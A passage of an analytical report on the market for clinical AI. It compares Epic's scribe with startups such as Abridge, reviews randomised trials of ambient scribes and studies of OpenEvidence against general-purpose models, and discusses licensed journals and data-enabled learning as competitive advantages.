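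Since the release, clear cases of a hospital dropping a startup for Epic have been hard to find, but some hospitals have committed to Epic's tools from the start. Penn State Health, which has six hospitals, signed up for Epic's full set of AI tools along with a new Epic record system that it expected to switch on in late 2026, according to *Health systems begin activating Epic’s new features* in Becker's Hospital Review. A startup would have had to sell its scribe to Penn State in the middle of that project.

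Other health systems have expanded their use of Abridge since Epic's scribe came on the market. Pennic reported that Northwestern Medicine began an enterprise-wide rollout in June 2026. WashU Medicine and BJC Health compared Abridge with similar products in a pilot involving nearly 500 physicians. The testing began in 2025, so it probably didn't include Epic's scribe. Their use of Abridge started with 450 clinicians and has been growing. In July, *AI platform reduces paperwork for WashU Medicine and BJC physicians* (Reynolds, 2026) described their choice of Abridge as a long-term commitment.

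WashU and BJC also use an Epic tool that suggests replies to patients' messages, according to WashU IT. So a hospital can buy a lot of AI from Epic and still use another vendor's product for its notes. Ko said that many Epic customers run DeepScribe alongside Epic, which may mean they divide the work in a similar way. KLAS describes the prevailing attitude as "Epic-first" but not automatic. Hospitals consider Epic's tool before others, then keep an outside product if it is more specialised, improves faster or has better evidence of its financial return.

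The vendors' own evidence needs careful reading. WashU IT repeated Abridge's figure that clinicians keep 85% of the text in its drafts, and estimated from that figure that clinicians spend 85% less time drafting notes. But clinicians have to read the whole draft to decide what to keep. Reynolds reported a more believable 20% fall in the time Abridge's users spent on notes after hours.

Abridge's customer count is also easy to misread. In August 2026 Abridge said that more than 300 health systems, representing over 250 million patients, had adopted its decision-support tool since April. The 250 million are patients those systems serve, not people whose visits Abridge has recorded, and a patient who uses two systems may be counted twice. Walker warns that scribe companies' customer lists can include pilots and that one health system may be piloting several scribes. A hospital could therefore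 be on Abridge's list and still choose Epic for most of its doctors.

### What the randomised trials found

If one scribe saves clinicians much more time than another, a hospital has a reason to pay extra for it. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* (Sucharitrak, 2026), based on a literature search up to June 2026, cites three randomised trials of ambient scribes, at UCLA, the University of Wisconsin and Duke University.

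The UCLA trial reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX, use Nabla or work as usual. It ran for two months from November 2024. Time spent in notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). It fell by 1.7% with DAX, too small a change to distinguish from no effect.

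The trial provides only weak evidence that Nabla is the better product. The two results differ by 7.8 percentage points, and the margin of error on that difference is roughly 7.7 points if the three groups were about equally variable. The physicians also rated the two products' performance as similar.

Physicians used DAX in 33.5% of their visits and Nabla in 29.5%. About 15% of those who received a scribe never used it, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Because of this low use, averages understate a scribe's effect in the visits where doctors turn it on. eMarketer's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* reported that Nabla saved 23 seconds per note and DAX saved 5. If all of Nabla's saving came from the visits in which physicians used it, it saved about 78 seconds in each.

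Both scribes seemed to help with burnout. Scores on a 40-point scale of burnout and working conditions improved by 2.8 points with DAX and 2.7 with Nabla, relative to the control group. So DAX did about as well as Nabla on well-being, even though it didn't measurably save time. The physicians knew whether they had a scribe, which could have affected their answers.

At the University of Wisconsin, 66 clinicians started using Abridge in three waves, in random order. Clinicians still waiting served as the comparison group. Afshar and Baumann (2026) state in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that the university bought its licences and that Abridge gave no funding.

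Documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. It still fell by about 20 minutes when Afshar and Baumann removed the most extreme 0.5% of observations. The reduction in work outside normal hours was less robust, losing statistical significance without the top 3% of observations.

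Exhaustion and disengagement also fell in the Wisconsin trial. The share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Professional fulfilment, the trial's other main outcome, rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

The trials don't show whether Abridge is better than the UCLA products, Nabla and DAX, even though its results look much stronger. Clinicians in Abridge's Wisconsin trial had to be willing to use a scribe, see at least 20 patients a week and own an Apple device, and half of them used Abridge for 71% or more of their notes. Clinicians this keen and busy would probably have saved more time with Nabla or DAX too.

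*Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) reports a Duke trial in which physicians each used two scribes. Both reduced burnout, but one saved more time and gave greater satisfaction. This is the best evidence that the choice of scribe matters. However, the paper's conclusion identifies the better scribe only as "Product B" and the other as "Product A", which makes the result less useful to buyers.

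None of the three studies can show how Epic's scribe compares. The UCLA and Wisconsin trials tested other products. Dr. Jayne (2026) discussed the Duke article in *Curbside Consult with Dr. Jayne 3/23/26* less than seven weeks after Epic released AI Charting, so neither product in the article can realistically have been Epic's. DAX's weak result at UCLA isn't much of a guide either, because Epic's scribe, though it uses Microsoft technology, has access to more of the record and came out more than a year later.

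Larger studies without randomisation suggest modest savings. A comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians found small reductions in documentation time. One of the researchers told Mass General Brigham that these reductions were unlikely to explain all of the change in burnout. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that physicians who used their scribe heavily in a pilot at one medical group saved 13.6 minutes a day on notes. Most participants believed they were saving hours of after-hours work each week, but the pilot found no significant change in burnout.

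Clinicians' impressions are a poor way to choose between scribes. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* cites a study of 252 physicians in which 86.5% thought their documentation time had fallen, but those who thought so were no more likely to have saved time by objective measures. Hospitals that pick a product because its pilot users liked it may be choosing the most pleasant scribe rather than the fastest. That makes sense if they mainly want to keep their doctors, but it makes a premium harder to justify to a finance department.

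### How much more a startup's scribe must save

Suppose a hospital can choose between Epic's scribe and a startup's that costs $2,000 more per clinician per year, which is roughly the gap between Epic's rumoured price and the prices Walker reports for Abridge and Ambience. If an hour of a clinician's time is worth $150, the startup's scribe has to save each clinician about 13 more hours a year than Epic's to justify its price (2,000 ÷ 150), or about 3.5 minutes a day over 230 working days.

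Nabla and DAX differed by 18 seconds per note at UCLA, which adds up to just over 3.5 minutes in a day with 12 notes. If differences of that size are real and the startup's product is the faster one, that small saving is enough to justify its price, even though Epic's product is much cheaper.

But the hospital collects the $150 only if it can turn the time saved into something it values. Three and a half minutes is too short for another appointment, and a doctor who goes home slightly earlier doesn't add to revenue. Wisconsin's savings since the trial are more tangible. It has extended Abridge to 556 clinicians and cut the number who use virtual scribes (usually people who listen in remotely) from 250 to 35, which reduced costs by $4.4 million. Any adequate AI scribe might have done the same, so those savings are a reason to buy one, but not to pay extra for Abridge.

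Better coding could be worth more than the time saved. Professional coders rated how well the diagnosis codes in a sample of 6,110 notes from the Wisconsin trial complied with the rules. Notes written with Abridge scored 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for notes written without it. If Abridge has even part of that advantage over Epic's scribe, it might earn back the $2,000 through fewer rejected claims.

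A hospital could test this itself, but it would need a larger trial than Wisconsin's, whose estimate of time saved had a margin of error of about 5 minutes a day. That is more than the difference that matters. A trial of similar design would need more than 300 clinicians to have a good chance of detecting a 3.5-minute difference between two scribes. The WashU and BJC pilot had enough clinicians to do this.

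The result might not stay valid for long. Afshar and Baumann point out that the vendor can change the software without notice, so the scribe clinicians use in week 15 may work differently from the one they used in week 2. Epic and the startups are both updating their products quickly, so a hospital that signs a five-year contract based on a trial will spend most of those years using software that the trial didn't test.

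## Whether licensed medical sources keep rivals out and improve answers

Epic can build a scribe because its customers already hold the charts and conduct the visits. But journal publishers own much of the literature that a medical-evidence tool needs, so investors who see proprietary data as a barrier point to OpenEvidence's agreements with those publishers. Sacra's *OpenEvidence's licensed journal moat*, for example, attributes the company's competitive advantage to "exclusive licensing agreements with major medical publishers".

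The licences protect OpenEvidence only if rivals can't get the same text and the text improves answers enough for doctors to care. Otherwise, rivals could either license the text and improve their own answers, or do without it and lose nothing.

### What OpenEvidence has licensed

A company without licences can still search PubMed abstracts, open-access papers and public guidelines. A licence adds the full text of paywalled articles, which may contain the only answer to a question as specific as Nadler's about psoriasis.

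OpenEvidence has announced agreements with most of the best-known medical publishers:

- NEJM Group, in February 2025. The multi-year agreement covers everything published since 1990 in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and four sister titles, including multimedia, according to OpenEvidence (2025).
- The JAMA Network, in June 2025. OpenEvidence can use full text and multimedia from 13 journals, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*.
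- Wiley, in March 2026. *Wiley and OpenEvidence Partner to Deliver Trusted Research to Physicians* lists more than 400 journals and books, plus the Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on a clinical question and often inform guidelines.
- The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, in May 2026. OpenEvidence and ACOG (2026) announced that the tool would include the college's clinical guidance.
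- Springer Nature, in August 2026. This is a "subscription agreement" for peer-reviewed content, according to *Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings* (2026).

The NEJM, Wiley and Springer Nature announcements don't describe the licences as exclusive, and neither does Fierce Healthcare's account of the JAMA agreement. Springer Nature's licence is part of a general scheme for selling data to companies for AI, so a competitor could presumably subscribe too.

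Nadler nevertheless spoke as if the content would be hard to find elsewhere. At the time of the JAMA agreement, he compared OpenEvidence to Disney+, because doctors would have to use it to search the top journals, just as people have to use Disney+ to stream *Moana*. The comparison stopped being accurate after about ten months.

### Rivals with the same journals

In April 2026, Abridge (2026) announced its own multi-year agreements with NEJM Group and the JAMA Network. David Sampson, NEJM Group's chief publishing officer, welcomed Abridge as a partner, as he had welcomed OpenEvidence in 2025. By August, Abridge also listed content from the American Diabetes Association, the American Academy of Family Physicians, and neurology and cancer journals.

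NEJM Group signed at least one more company that month. Jiro Health's *Jiro Announces Content Agreement with NEJM Group to Connect Medical Evidence* (2026) describes a licence for more than three decades of articles, which Jiro will show to clinicians according to their specialty and patients. Sacra's word "exclusive" is therefore wrong for the two best-known names on OpenEvidence's list, at least for retrieval.

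Training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers, is a separate matter. Nadler claimed in 2025 that only OpenEvidence had NEJM's permission to train, which may still be true. NEJM Group's *Copyright Information* reserves the rights to AI training, and neither OpenEvidence nor Abridge mentions training in the announcement of its NEJM agreement.

The right to train a model on licensed articles is probably worth less than it sounds. Training can't cover a clinical trial published after it ended. Wiley expects its feed to deliver new articles to OpenEvidence within a day of online publication, according to R&D World. Wiley's Jarrett told the magazine that OpenEvidence uses AI for search at least as much as for summarising. Doctors see a quotation or chart from the source and a link, but need their own subscription to open the full article.

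Wolters Kluwer is in a stronger position than OpenEvidence because it owns UpToDate and can decide which competitors may use it. It lets Abridge use UpToDate, but only at hospitals that subscribe to it. A hospital that cancels its subscription presumably also loses the articles inside Abridge, so the partnership protects Wolters Kluwer's existing business. But Wolters Kluwer doesn't own the trials that UpToDate's experts write about, so rivals can summarise them too, as OpenEvidence does automatically.

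Non-exclusive licences can still keep out small companies. Suppose the full set of journals costs a fixed $14 million a year. That comes to about $20 for each of the 703,265 clinicians who used OpenEvidence in June 2026, but $700 each for a newcomer with 20,000 users. The announcements don't include prices. If publishers charge by use, the newcomer's disadvantage mostly disappears. Even a large fixed fee wouldn't keep out Abridge, Epic or OpenAI.

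The licences also make OpenEvidence dependent on publishers. When a multi-year agreement ends, a publisher whose articles have become essential to the product can ask for more money. If the articles make OpenEvidence hard to displace, publishers are well placed to take a share of the resulting profit.

### The study that put general-purpose models ahead

*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* compares OpenEvidence and UpToDate's Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin published the study in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026.

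TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that Gemini got 97.4% of 500 MedQA exam questions right, GPT 94.2%, Claude 90.2%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. Claude got three more questions right than OpenEvidence. GPT's lead over OpenEvidence was much wider on 500 prompts from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that scores answers against criteria from physicians, where GPT scored 88 out of 100 and OpenEvidence scored 62.6.

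In the referee reports the journal published, one referee harshly criticized the first draft. The draft relied only on MedQA and HealthBench. A single OpenAI model graded the HealthBench answers, and another OpenAI model was among the top performers. The referee called this "epistemic circularity" and added that the general-purpose models might have seen both public benchmarks during training.

Vishwanath's team replaced the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three general-purpose models it was testing. The referee thought this was still somewhat circular and wanted physicians' judgements to be the primary evidence, and the team agreed.

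The team took 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had asked the hospital's private version of GPT. Twelve physicians, three per answer, scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Gemini averaged 3.62, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52. OpenEvidence averaged 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17, about the same as the AI summary at the top of a Google search (3.27).

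All 12 physicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools, so the difference in averages is unlikely to be due to chance. They agreed much less about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.10 to 0.20, although most disagreements were by a single point.

OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84. If the overall score is a plain average of the four ratings, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three. The systems did not differ significantly in how often physicians flagged harmful content or invented facts. UpToDate's most obvious problem was refusing to answer 19% of the questions.

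The comparison was uneven in two ways. The team used programming interfaces (APIs) for the general-purpose models but typed questions into the clinical tools through a browser, because those tools had no public API. OpenEvidence's MedQA and HealthBench answers also dated from September 2025, while the general-purpose models answered in February 2026. This date gap doesn't affect the 100 hospital questions, which every system answered in February.

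The team didn't assess the quality of the citations. This is the most important gap for judging licensed text, because the benefit of good sources should be most visible in the citations.

### OpenEvidence's response

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. The company alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the researchers had asked to use its API to power their own competing medical AI and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann of NYU Langone replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests and stood by its results.

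If the allegation is true, readers should have known about it. A plan to build a competing product could have influenced which questions the team picked, but it is unlikely to have affected the scores, because the physicians didn't know which system they were grading.

Nadler also accused the team of "naked intellectual dishonesty" for using benchmarks that might have been in the general-purpose models' training data. This is a fair objection to the MedQA and HealthBench results, but it doesn't apply to the 100 hospital questions, which had never been public. Three months later, OpenEvidence used MedQA itself, announcing that its Darwin model had answered every question correctly, as Bruce reported.

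Darwin's perfect score is weak evidence about the value of licensed journals. Gemini had already scored 97.4% on the NYU team's sample, so there was almost no room to improve, and exam results don't show whether a model learned an answer from a licensed article or from free material.

UpToDate's better objection was that nobody outside the team can reproduce the physicians' part of the study, because the researchers published their scoring guide and some sample questions but not the full set of 100.

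### The study that put OpenEvidence ahead

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026. 149 physicians across the US compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which systems had produced them. The other systems were Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, all three with web search on.

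The study's main measure is the win difference, the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost, with ties counted as neither. The physicians made 1,156 comparisons in total, but the main analysis covers only the 100 physicians who saw answers without citations. In that analysis, OpenEvidence had a win difference of 24.7 points on accuracy (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 30.8), compared with −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5.

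Physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate than Claude in 38.1% of comparisons. In the rest, they either preferred Claude or saw no difference, so the 24.7% figure doesn't mean that OpenEvidence was right that much more often. When Feng and colleagues counted only the answers that physicians rated "much better", OpenEvidence's accuracy lead shrank to 9.6 points.

OpenEvidence had a larger lead on the authority of its sources, at 38.8 points. This is odd because the physicians in the main analysis hadn't seen any citations, so they must have judged the sources by what the text mentioned or by a general impression.

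A smaller group of 49 physicians did see the citations, and their ratings are more informative. They gave OpenEvidence a 59.3-point lead on sources. Its lead on how easily a doctor could verify the answer was 59.7 points, compared with 26.2 in the main analysis. This is the best sign in any of the studies that OpenEvidence's library matters to doctors. But citations can also reveal which product wrote an answer, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, and a rival with the same journals could cite them too.

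OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, emailed the survey and paid the physicians who took part. Of the 12,000 physicians it contacted, 214 responded (1.8%) and 149 finished. Slightly over half of those who finished had OpenEvidence accounts. They favoured its answers on accuracy by 33.8 points, compared with 22.6 points among physicians without accounts, so familiarity seems to explain some of the lead but not most of it.

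The study is also more trustworthy because none of the researchers were affiliated with OpenEvidence and they set their analysis plan before seeing the data. They published the questions, answers and ratings, so critics can check the work in ways they can't check the NYU study. Longer answers don't fully explain OpenEvidence's lead, because it still led on accuracy by 17.2 points in comparisons where its answer was shorter.

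The more basic problem is that OpenEvidence has built its product around the questions its own users ask. Feng and colleagues found the result unsurprising for that reason and attributed it to engineering and customisation, not licensed journals.

### NOHARM and errors of omission

The NOHARM study, which let physicians choose their own tools for some cases, also tested AI systems working alone. In the July 2026 version, Wu and colleagues compared four clinical tools that use retrieval with 20 notable general and medical models. They started with 100 cases based on requests that primary-care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, then made ten variants of each by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice.

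Board-certified physicians, mostly specialists, rated 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging follow-up. An AI grader checked which of those actions each answer recommended. Recommending a harmful action is an error of commission, and leaving out an action the patient needs is an error of omission.

Serious errors count for much more than minor ones because each action has a weight of 1, 8 or 24, depending on whether getting it wrong could cause mild, moderate or severe harm. Say a patient needs one action weighted 24, two weighted 8 and four weighted 1, for a total of 44. An answer that omits only the most important action covers six of the seven, but its recall, the weighted share of needed actions it covers, is 20/44, or 45%.

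The other half of the score is precision, the weighted share of recommended actions that are appropriate. The final score, F1, is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. In this example, an answer with perfect precision scores only 0.63.

The four clinical tools made potentially severe errors least often, and Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among them. As a group, they also had higher F1 scores than the four best general-purpose models, whichever prompt the researchers used. Depending on the system, potentially severe errors occurred in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, whereas doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37%.

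More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. These may be harder for a doctor to notice than dangerous recommendations, because an answer that lacks a critical test can look complete. The 80% figure may be somewhat inflated, because the AI grader often marked an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it.

Licensed journals probably wouldn't prevent most of these omissions. Many involved counselling and follow-up, such as telling a patient when to come back, which doesn't require access to licensed journals. General-purpose models improved when the prompt asked for a complete consultation, while the clinical tools got worse, probably because the tools' makers had already built in similar instructions. The clinical tools still outperformed the general-purpose models with every prompt, so better instructions can't be their whole advantage.

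Physicians in the study who used GPT-5.4 often left its useful suggestions out of their plans. Adding all of its suggestions to their own plans would have produced better plans than either the physicians or the model produced separately. If a company uses licensed articles to make its answers slightly more complete, much of the improvement may therefore never reach the patient.

### NOHARM with newer models

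The July results included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which are newer than the models tested in the other two studies. Lazarus (2026) reported in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI* that Doximity's assistant, Ask, came first. Nadler objected that a rigorous study wouldn't let "AIs with perfect memories" ask for a second attempt, and pointed out that NOHARM had not passed peer review.

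One company asked Wu and colleagues to repeat a manual test because it had been updating its system at the time, and they published both results. They had also made some of their cases public in June, so a system could have memorised them. To see how memorisation would affect scores, they trained one model on the public cases and gave another the answers in its prompt. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the study showed that pattern.

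This makes simple memorisation unlikely, but a company could still have made general improvements to its product after reading the public cases. The ranking of the clinical tools matters less than Nadler's objection implies, because the study couldn't reliably separate them. OpenEvidence also advertised another NOHARM result that month, the figures on which tools physicians chose.

### Why the studies disagree

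| | Vishwanath | Feng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions came from | A hospital's private GPT | OpenEvidence | Requests to Stanford specialists |
| Who graded the answers | 12 physicians, one answer at a time | 149 physicians, in pairs | An AI grader, using physicians' ratings of actions |
| Access to clinical tools | Browser | API | API in the main test |
| Date of the real-question test | February 2026 | June 2026 | May and June 2026 (API) |
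| Ahead | General-purpose models | OpenEvidence | Four clinical tools |

In both the NYU study and the study by Feng and colleagues, the questions came from the same kind of product that won. Doctors may take different questions to different products. Adam Rodman, one of NOHARM's senior researchers, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If many doctors do the same, each product's records will be full of the questions it handles best. NOHARM avoids this problem because its cases came from neither kind of product.

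The source of the questions can't fully explain the different results, though, because both the NYU team and Feng and colleagues also used HealthBench. OpenEvidence finished more than 25 points behind GPT in the NYU study, but it had an accuracy win difference of 14.1 points in Feng and colleagues' study, where physicians compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions.

The NYU study used AI graders, but biased grading can't easily explain why OpenEvidence did so badly on HealthBench in that study. When Feng and colleagues had AI models repeat the physicians' comparisons, the models ranked the systems quite differently from the physicians, and GPT-5.5 rated its own answers especially favorably. But like the physicians, the AI graders mostly ranked OpenEvidence first.

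Changes to the products may explain more, because Feng and colleagues tested OpenEvidence about nine months after it answered the NYU team's HealthBench prompts, and the company could have improved it considerably in that time. They also asked physicians which answer was better, while the NYU team's graders checked each answer against a fixed list of criteria, so a short, useful answer could lose marks for leaving out something on the list.

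How researchers access a product could also affect its scores. Every clinical product that Wu and colleagues tested both by hand and through the API scored lower by hand. The two tests were run on different dates, so the method may not be the cause. If it is, the NYU study underestimated what the clinical tools can do but may have come closer to what doctors see, since doctors use the app.

The scoring also differed. The NYU study included clarity among its four ratings, and the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that this kind of overall judgement favours general-purpose models because they are more fluent. NOHARM scores the actions an answer recommends, regardless of wording.

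The results make it likely that the best clinical tools were at least as good as general-purpose models by mid-2026, and better on complicated requests for specialist advice. NOHARM deserves the most weight because no vendor supplied its questions and the clinical tools kept their advantage across several prompts. That advantage may not last, since none of the three studies tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was selling to businesses by September.

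### The missing test of licensed text

All three studies compared whole products. OpenEvidence differs from Claude in its models, instructions, search software and page layout as well as its journals, so any of these could account for a difference in scores. OpenAI's test of Astra for Law came closer to isolating the effect of the sources, because it compared the same model with and without the legal additions. But those additions included both instructions and a search index, and the index was largely public material.

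A good test would compare two versions of a medical-evidence tool that differ only in the sources they search. One would search only abstracts, open-access papers and public guidelines, while the other would also search licensed full text. Both would use the same model and prompt and give the model the same number of passages. Specialists would compare the answers without knowing which version produced them, and check whether each citation supported its claim.

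The researchers would also have to separate the value of the text from the prestige of the journal. Doctors might trust an answer more because it cites the *New England Journal of Medicine*, even if a free guideline gives the same advice. Half of the specialists could see the journals' names and the other half the same passages without them. If the specialists preferred licensed text only when they could see the names, the licence would be helping to sell the product without improving its medical advice.

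The choice of questions matters as much as the number. If paywalled text helps with only one question in 20, a 40-point improvement on those questions raises the overall average by only two points, which most studies would miss. Researchers should identify in advance the questions whose answers appear only in licensed articles and report those results separately. They should also take questions from several sources, because the results of existing studies closely followed which product had supplied the questions.

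The test wouldn't have to be very large. Suppose specialists preferred the version with licensed text on 15% of questions, preferred the other version on 10% and saw no difference on the rest. With one comparison per question, the test would need about 780 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that five-point difference. Feng and colleagues collected more comparisons than that from physicians with no connection to the research.

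Removing one publisher at a time would show how much a rival loses without each one. The answers may barely change without NEJM, because guidelines and review articles often repeat the findings of important trials. They may change much more without Cochrane's reviews or a specialist society's guidance. Repeating the test with weaker and stronger models would help show whether the benefit of licensed text shrinks as models improve. If it does, a multi-year licence could be worth less at the end of its term than at the beginning.

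An outside researcher would struggle to run this test without the publishers' permission, but Abridge is well placed to run it. Healthcare Dive reported that Abridge's decision-support tool started with UpToDate and would add NEJM and JAMA later, so the company could have compared answers to the same questions before and after adding them. It can still send identical questions about invented patients through the tool at hospitals with and without UpToDate subscriptions, and compare the answers. Because the software is the same at both, any consistent difference would be due mainly to UpToDate's articles, which Wolters Kluwer owns.

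## Whether use creates knowledge that rivals cannot copy

Wolters Kluwer and the journal publishers can license the same articles to any company that pays, but only OpenEvidence holds the 270 million questions in the JAMA study. People who see learning from use as a lasting advantage argue that such records let a popular product improve in ways a newcomer can't match, however good its engineers are.

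### What users teach a product

Doctors' questions show where the literature leaves them unsure. If thousands of dermatologists ask which psoriasis drug is safe for patients with multiple sclerosis, and the tool finds only case reports, the company has discovered a gap that a catalogue of papers wouldn't reveal. It can then look for a better source or ask an expert.

An edit to a draft note marks a probable error, and the corrected text usually gives the right answer. Templates and stored phrases record local practice, such as a heart clinic's habit of starting each note with the latest scan result. A specialist who reviews an answer can add a judgement not found in any paper, such as that a trial's patients were too young for its result to apply to an 85-year-old.

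Some signals from use are much clearer than others. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, gives Google search and Spotify as rare cases where ordinary use reveals what people want and the software can learn from it automatically. But a doctor who reads an OpenEvidence answer and closes the app may have been satisfied or given up. The log looks the same either way, so the company has to ask the doctor or pay someone to judge the answer.

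### One correction to a note

A doctor tells a patient with a cough to stop taking lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, and try losartan instead. The scribe's draft lists both as current. The doctor deletes lisinopril and signs the note.

The vendor's software finds the deletion by comparing the draft with the signed note, but the comparison doesn't show why the doctor made it. The doctor may have fixed an error, shortened the note or used information that nobody said aloud. A reviewer or a second model then checks the transcript and labels the edit as "drug stopped during the visit but listed as current".

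The vendor removes the patient's identifying details and groups the example with similar ones. It then retrains its model on them or rewrites the model's instructions, and tests the new version on other notes to check whether the change has made anything else worse. Months later, a different doctor switches a patient from one drug to another, and the draft lists only the new drug.

This loop can break at several points:

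- The vendor may have no right to use the note for anything except that patient's care.
- The vendor may never see the edit. If clinicians correct drafts inside Epic instead of Abridge's own portal, Abridge needs the signed version back from Epic's system.
- Nobody may label the edit, which leaves the vendor with a pile of changes and no reasons.
- The vendor may not retrain. A small company that rents its model may be able to change only the instructions.

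The loop also fails when the doctor misses an error, because the signed note then looks like approval. Edits therefore reveal least about omissions, which were the most common errors in the test Kuhn cites. A reviewer can find omissions by comparing the note with the recording, even if the doctor changed nothing. Abridge's recordings could therefore be more valuable than doctors' edits, if hospitals let the company use them.

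### Who may use clinical data

Under HIPAA, a scribe company is usually a hospital's "business associate". It may use identifiable patient information for the purposes its contract allows and for a few administrative needs of its own. The contract clearly covers writing the patient's note. Training a model that other hospitals will use is harder to justify, because much of the benefit goes to the scribe company.

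Vendors can avoid much of this problem by de-identifying the data, if their contract with the hospital allows it. Under HIPAA, they can either remove 18 types of identifier, including names, most dates and voice prints, or have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. HIPAA then no longer restricts the data, although the contract still may.

Recorded conversations are harder to de-identify than notes because patients mention relatives, employers and towns, and their voices can identify them. A company may therefore find it easiest to keep the edited notes, which are less informative than the recordings.

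The parents at Akron agreed aloud to let a scribe record the visit, which isn't obviously an agreement to let the recording train a commercial product. HIPAA doesn't require a patient's permission to use properly de-identified data, so in practice the hospital's contract often determines whether the vendor can train on it.

OpenEvidence faced fewer restrictions at first because a question with no patient details falls outside HIPAA. Its terms with doctors mattered more than any hospital's contract. The free hospital integration that Hughes reported in December could attach questions to patients' charts, which would make the questions far more informative but also bring them under hospitals' contracts. OpenEvidence may therefore get better data but have less freedom to learn from it.

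### Learning for one customer and learning for all

Economists call this kind of improvement data-enabled learning. Customer data makes the product worth more to customers, sometimes while they are still using it. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) contrasts this with the learning that lowers a factory's costs as it makes more units.

Defensibility depends on who gets the improvement. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, call it "within-user learning" when a customer's data improves the product only for that customer, as when an AI scribe picks up one surgeon's phrasing. The surgeon would have to teach a new scribe the same habits, which makes switching harder, but the vendor gains no advantage with surgeons who have never used the product.

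"Across-user learning" improves the product for everyone. Correcting the lisinopril error is an example, because the next hospital gets the better model on its first day. Hagiu and Wright think companies are most defensible when they have both across-user and within-user learning.

If a contract forbids the vendor to use a hospital's data elsewhere, the vendor can still tune the product for that hospital, but the hospital's corrections don't improve the product for other customers. Hagiu describes the same arrangement for companies that buy customised language models, in which nothing the model learns from a customer goes into the general version and the customer finds it harder to leave with each year of use.

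The hospital can limit this effect by negotiating a contract that lets it take its templates, drafts and corrections to another vendor, which would make a later switch much easier. Hagiu doubts that this is simple, because activity logs contain the provider's data as well as the customer's. The hospital could probably recover its templates more easily than a model trained on five years of its edits.

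### How far a rival falls behind

Across-user learning protects the leader only if a rival with less data has a noticeably worse product. A simple learning curve is

error = *a* × *n*^(−*b*)

where *n* is the amount of data, *a* sets the overall level of error and *b* sets how quickly errors fall as data accumulates. A rival with a tenth of the leader's data makes 10^*b* times as many errors. The two values of *b* below are illustrations, not measurements of any product.

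| | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors made by a rival with a tenth of the data | 26% | 100% |
| Data the leader needs to halve its own errors | About 1,000 times as much | About 10 times as much |
| Reduction in *a* that lets the rival catch up | 21% | 50% |

Say the leader makes ten errors per hundred notes and *b* is 0.1. The rival makes 12.6, a difference that a hospital might miss in a short pilot. If each company then increases its data a thousandfold, the leader makes about five errors and the rival 6.3. The rival still makes 26% more errors, but the gap that customers see has halved to about 1.3 errors per hundred notes.

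The last row shows why better models threaten this advantage. If a newer general-purpose model gives the rival an *a* that is 21% lower, that cancels the benefit of the leader's tenfold lead in data at *b* = 0.1. The leader can adopt the same model, but it may have to redo its training and testing first.

Contracts also affect *n*. A company that is allowed to learn from only a third of its customers' notes makes about 12% more errors at *b* = 0.1, and 39% more at *b* = 0.3, than if it could use them all. A smaller company with more permissive contracts could therefore have more usable data than the market leader.

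In the formula, errors keep falling indefinitely, which favors the leader. In practice, they often level off. Hagiu and Wright give the example of smart thermostats, which need only a little use to learn when a household wants heat. Nest was first to market, yet it faces strong competition from Ecobee and Honeywell.

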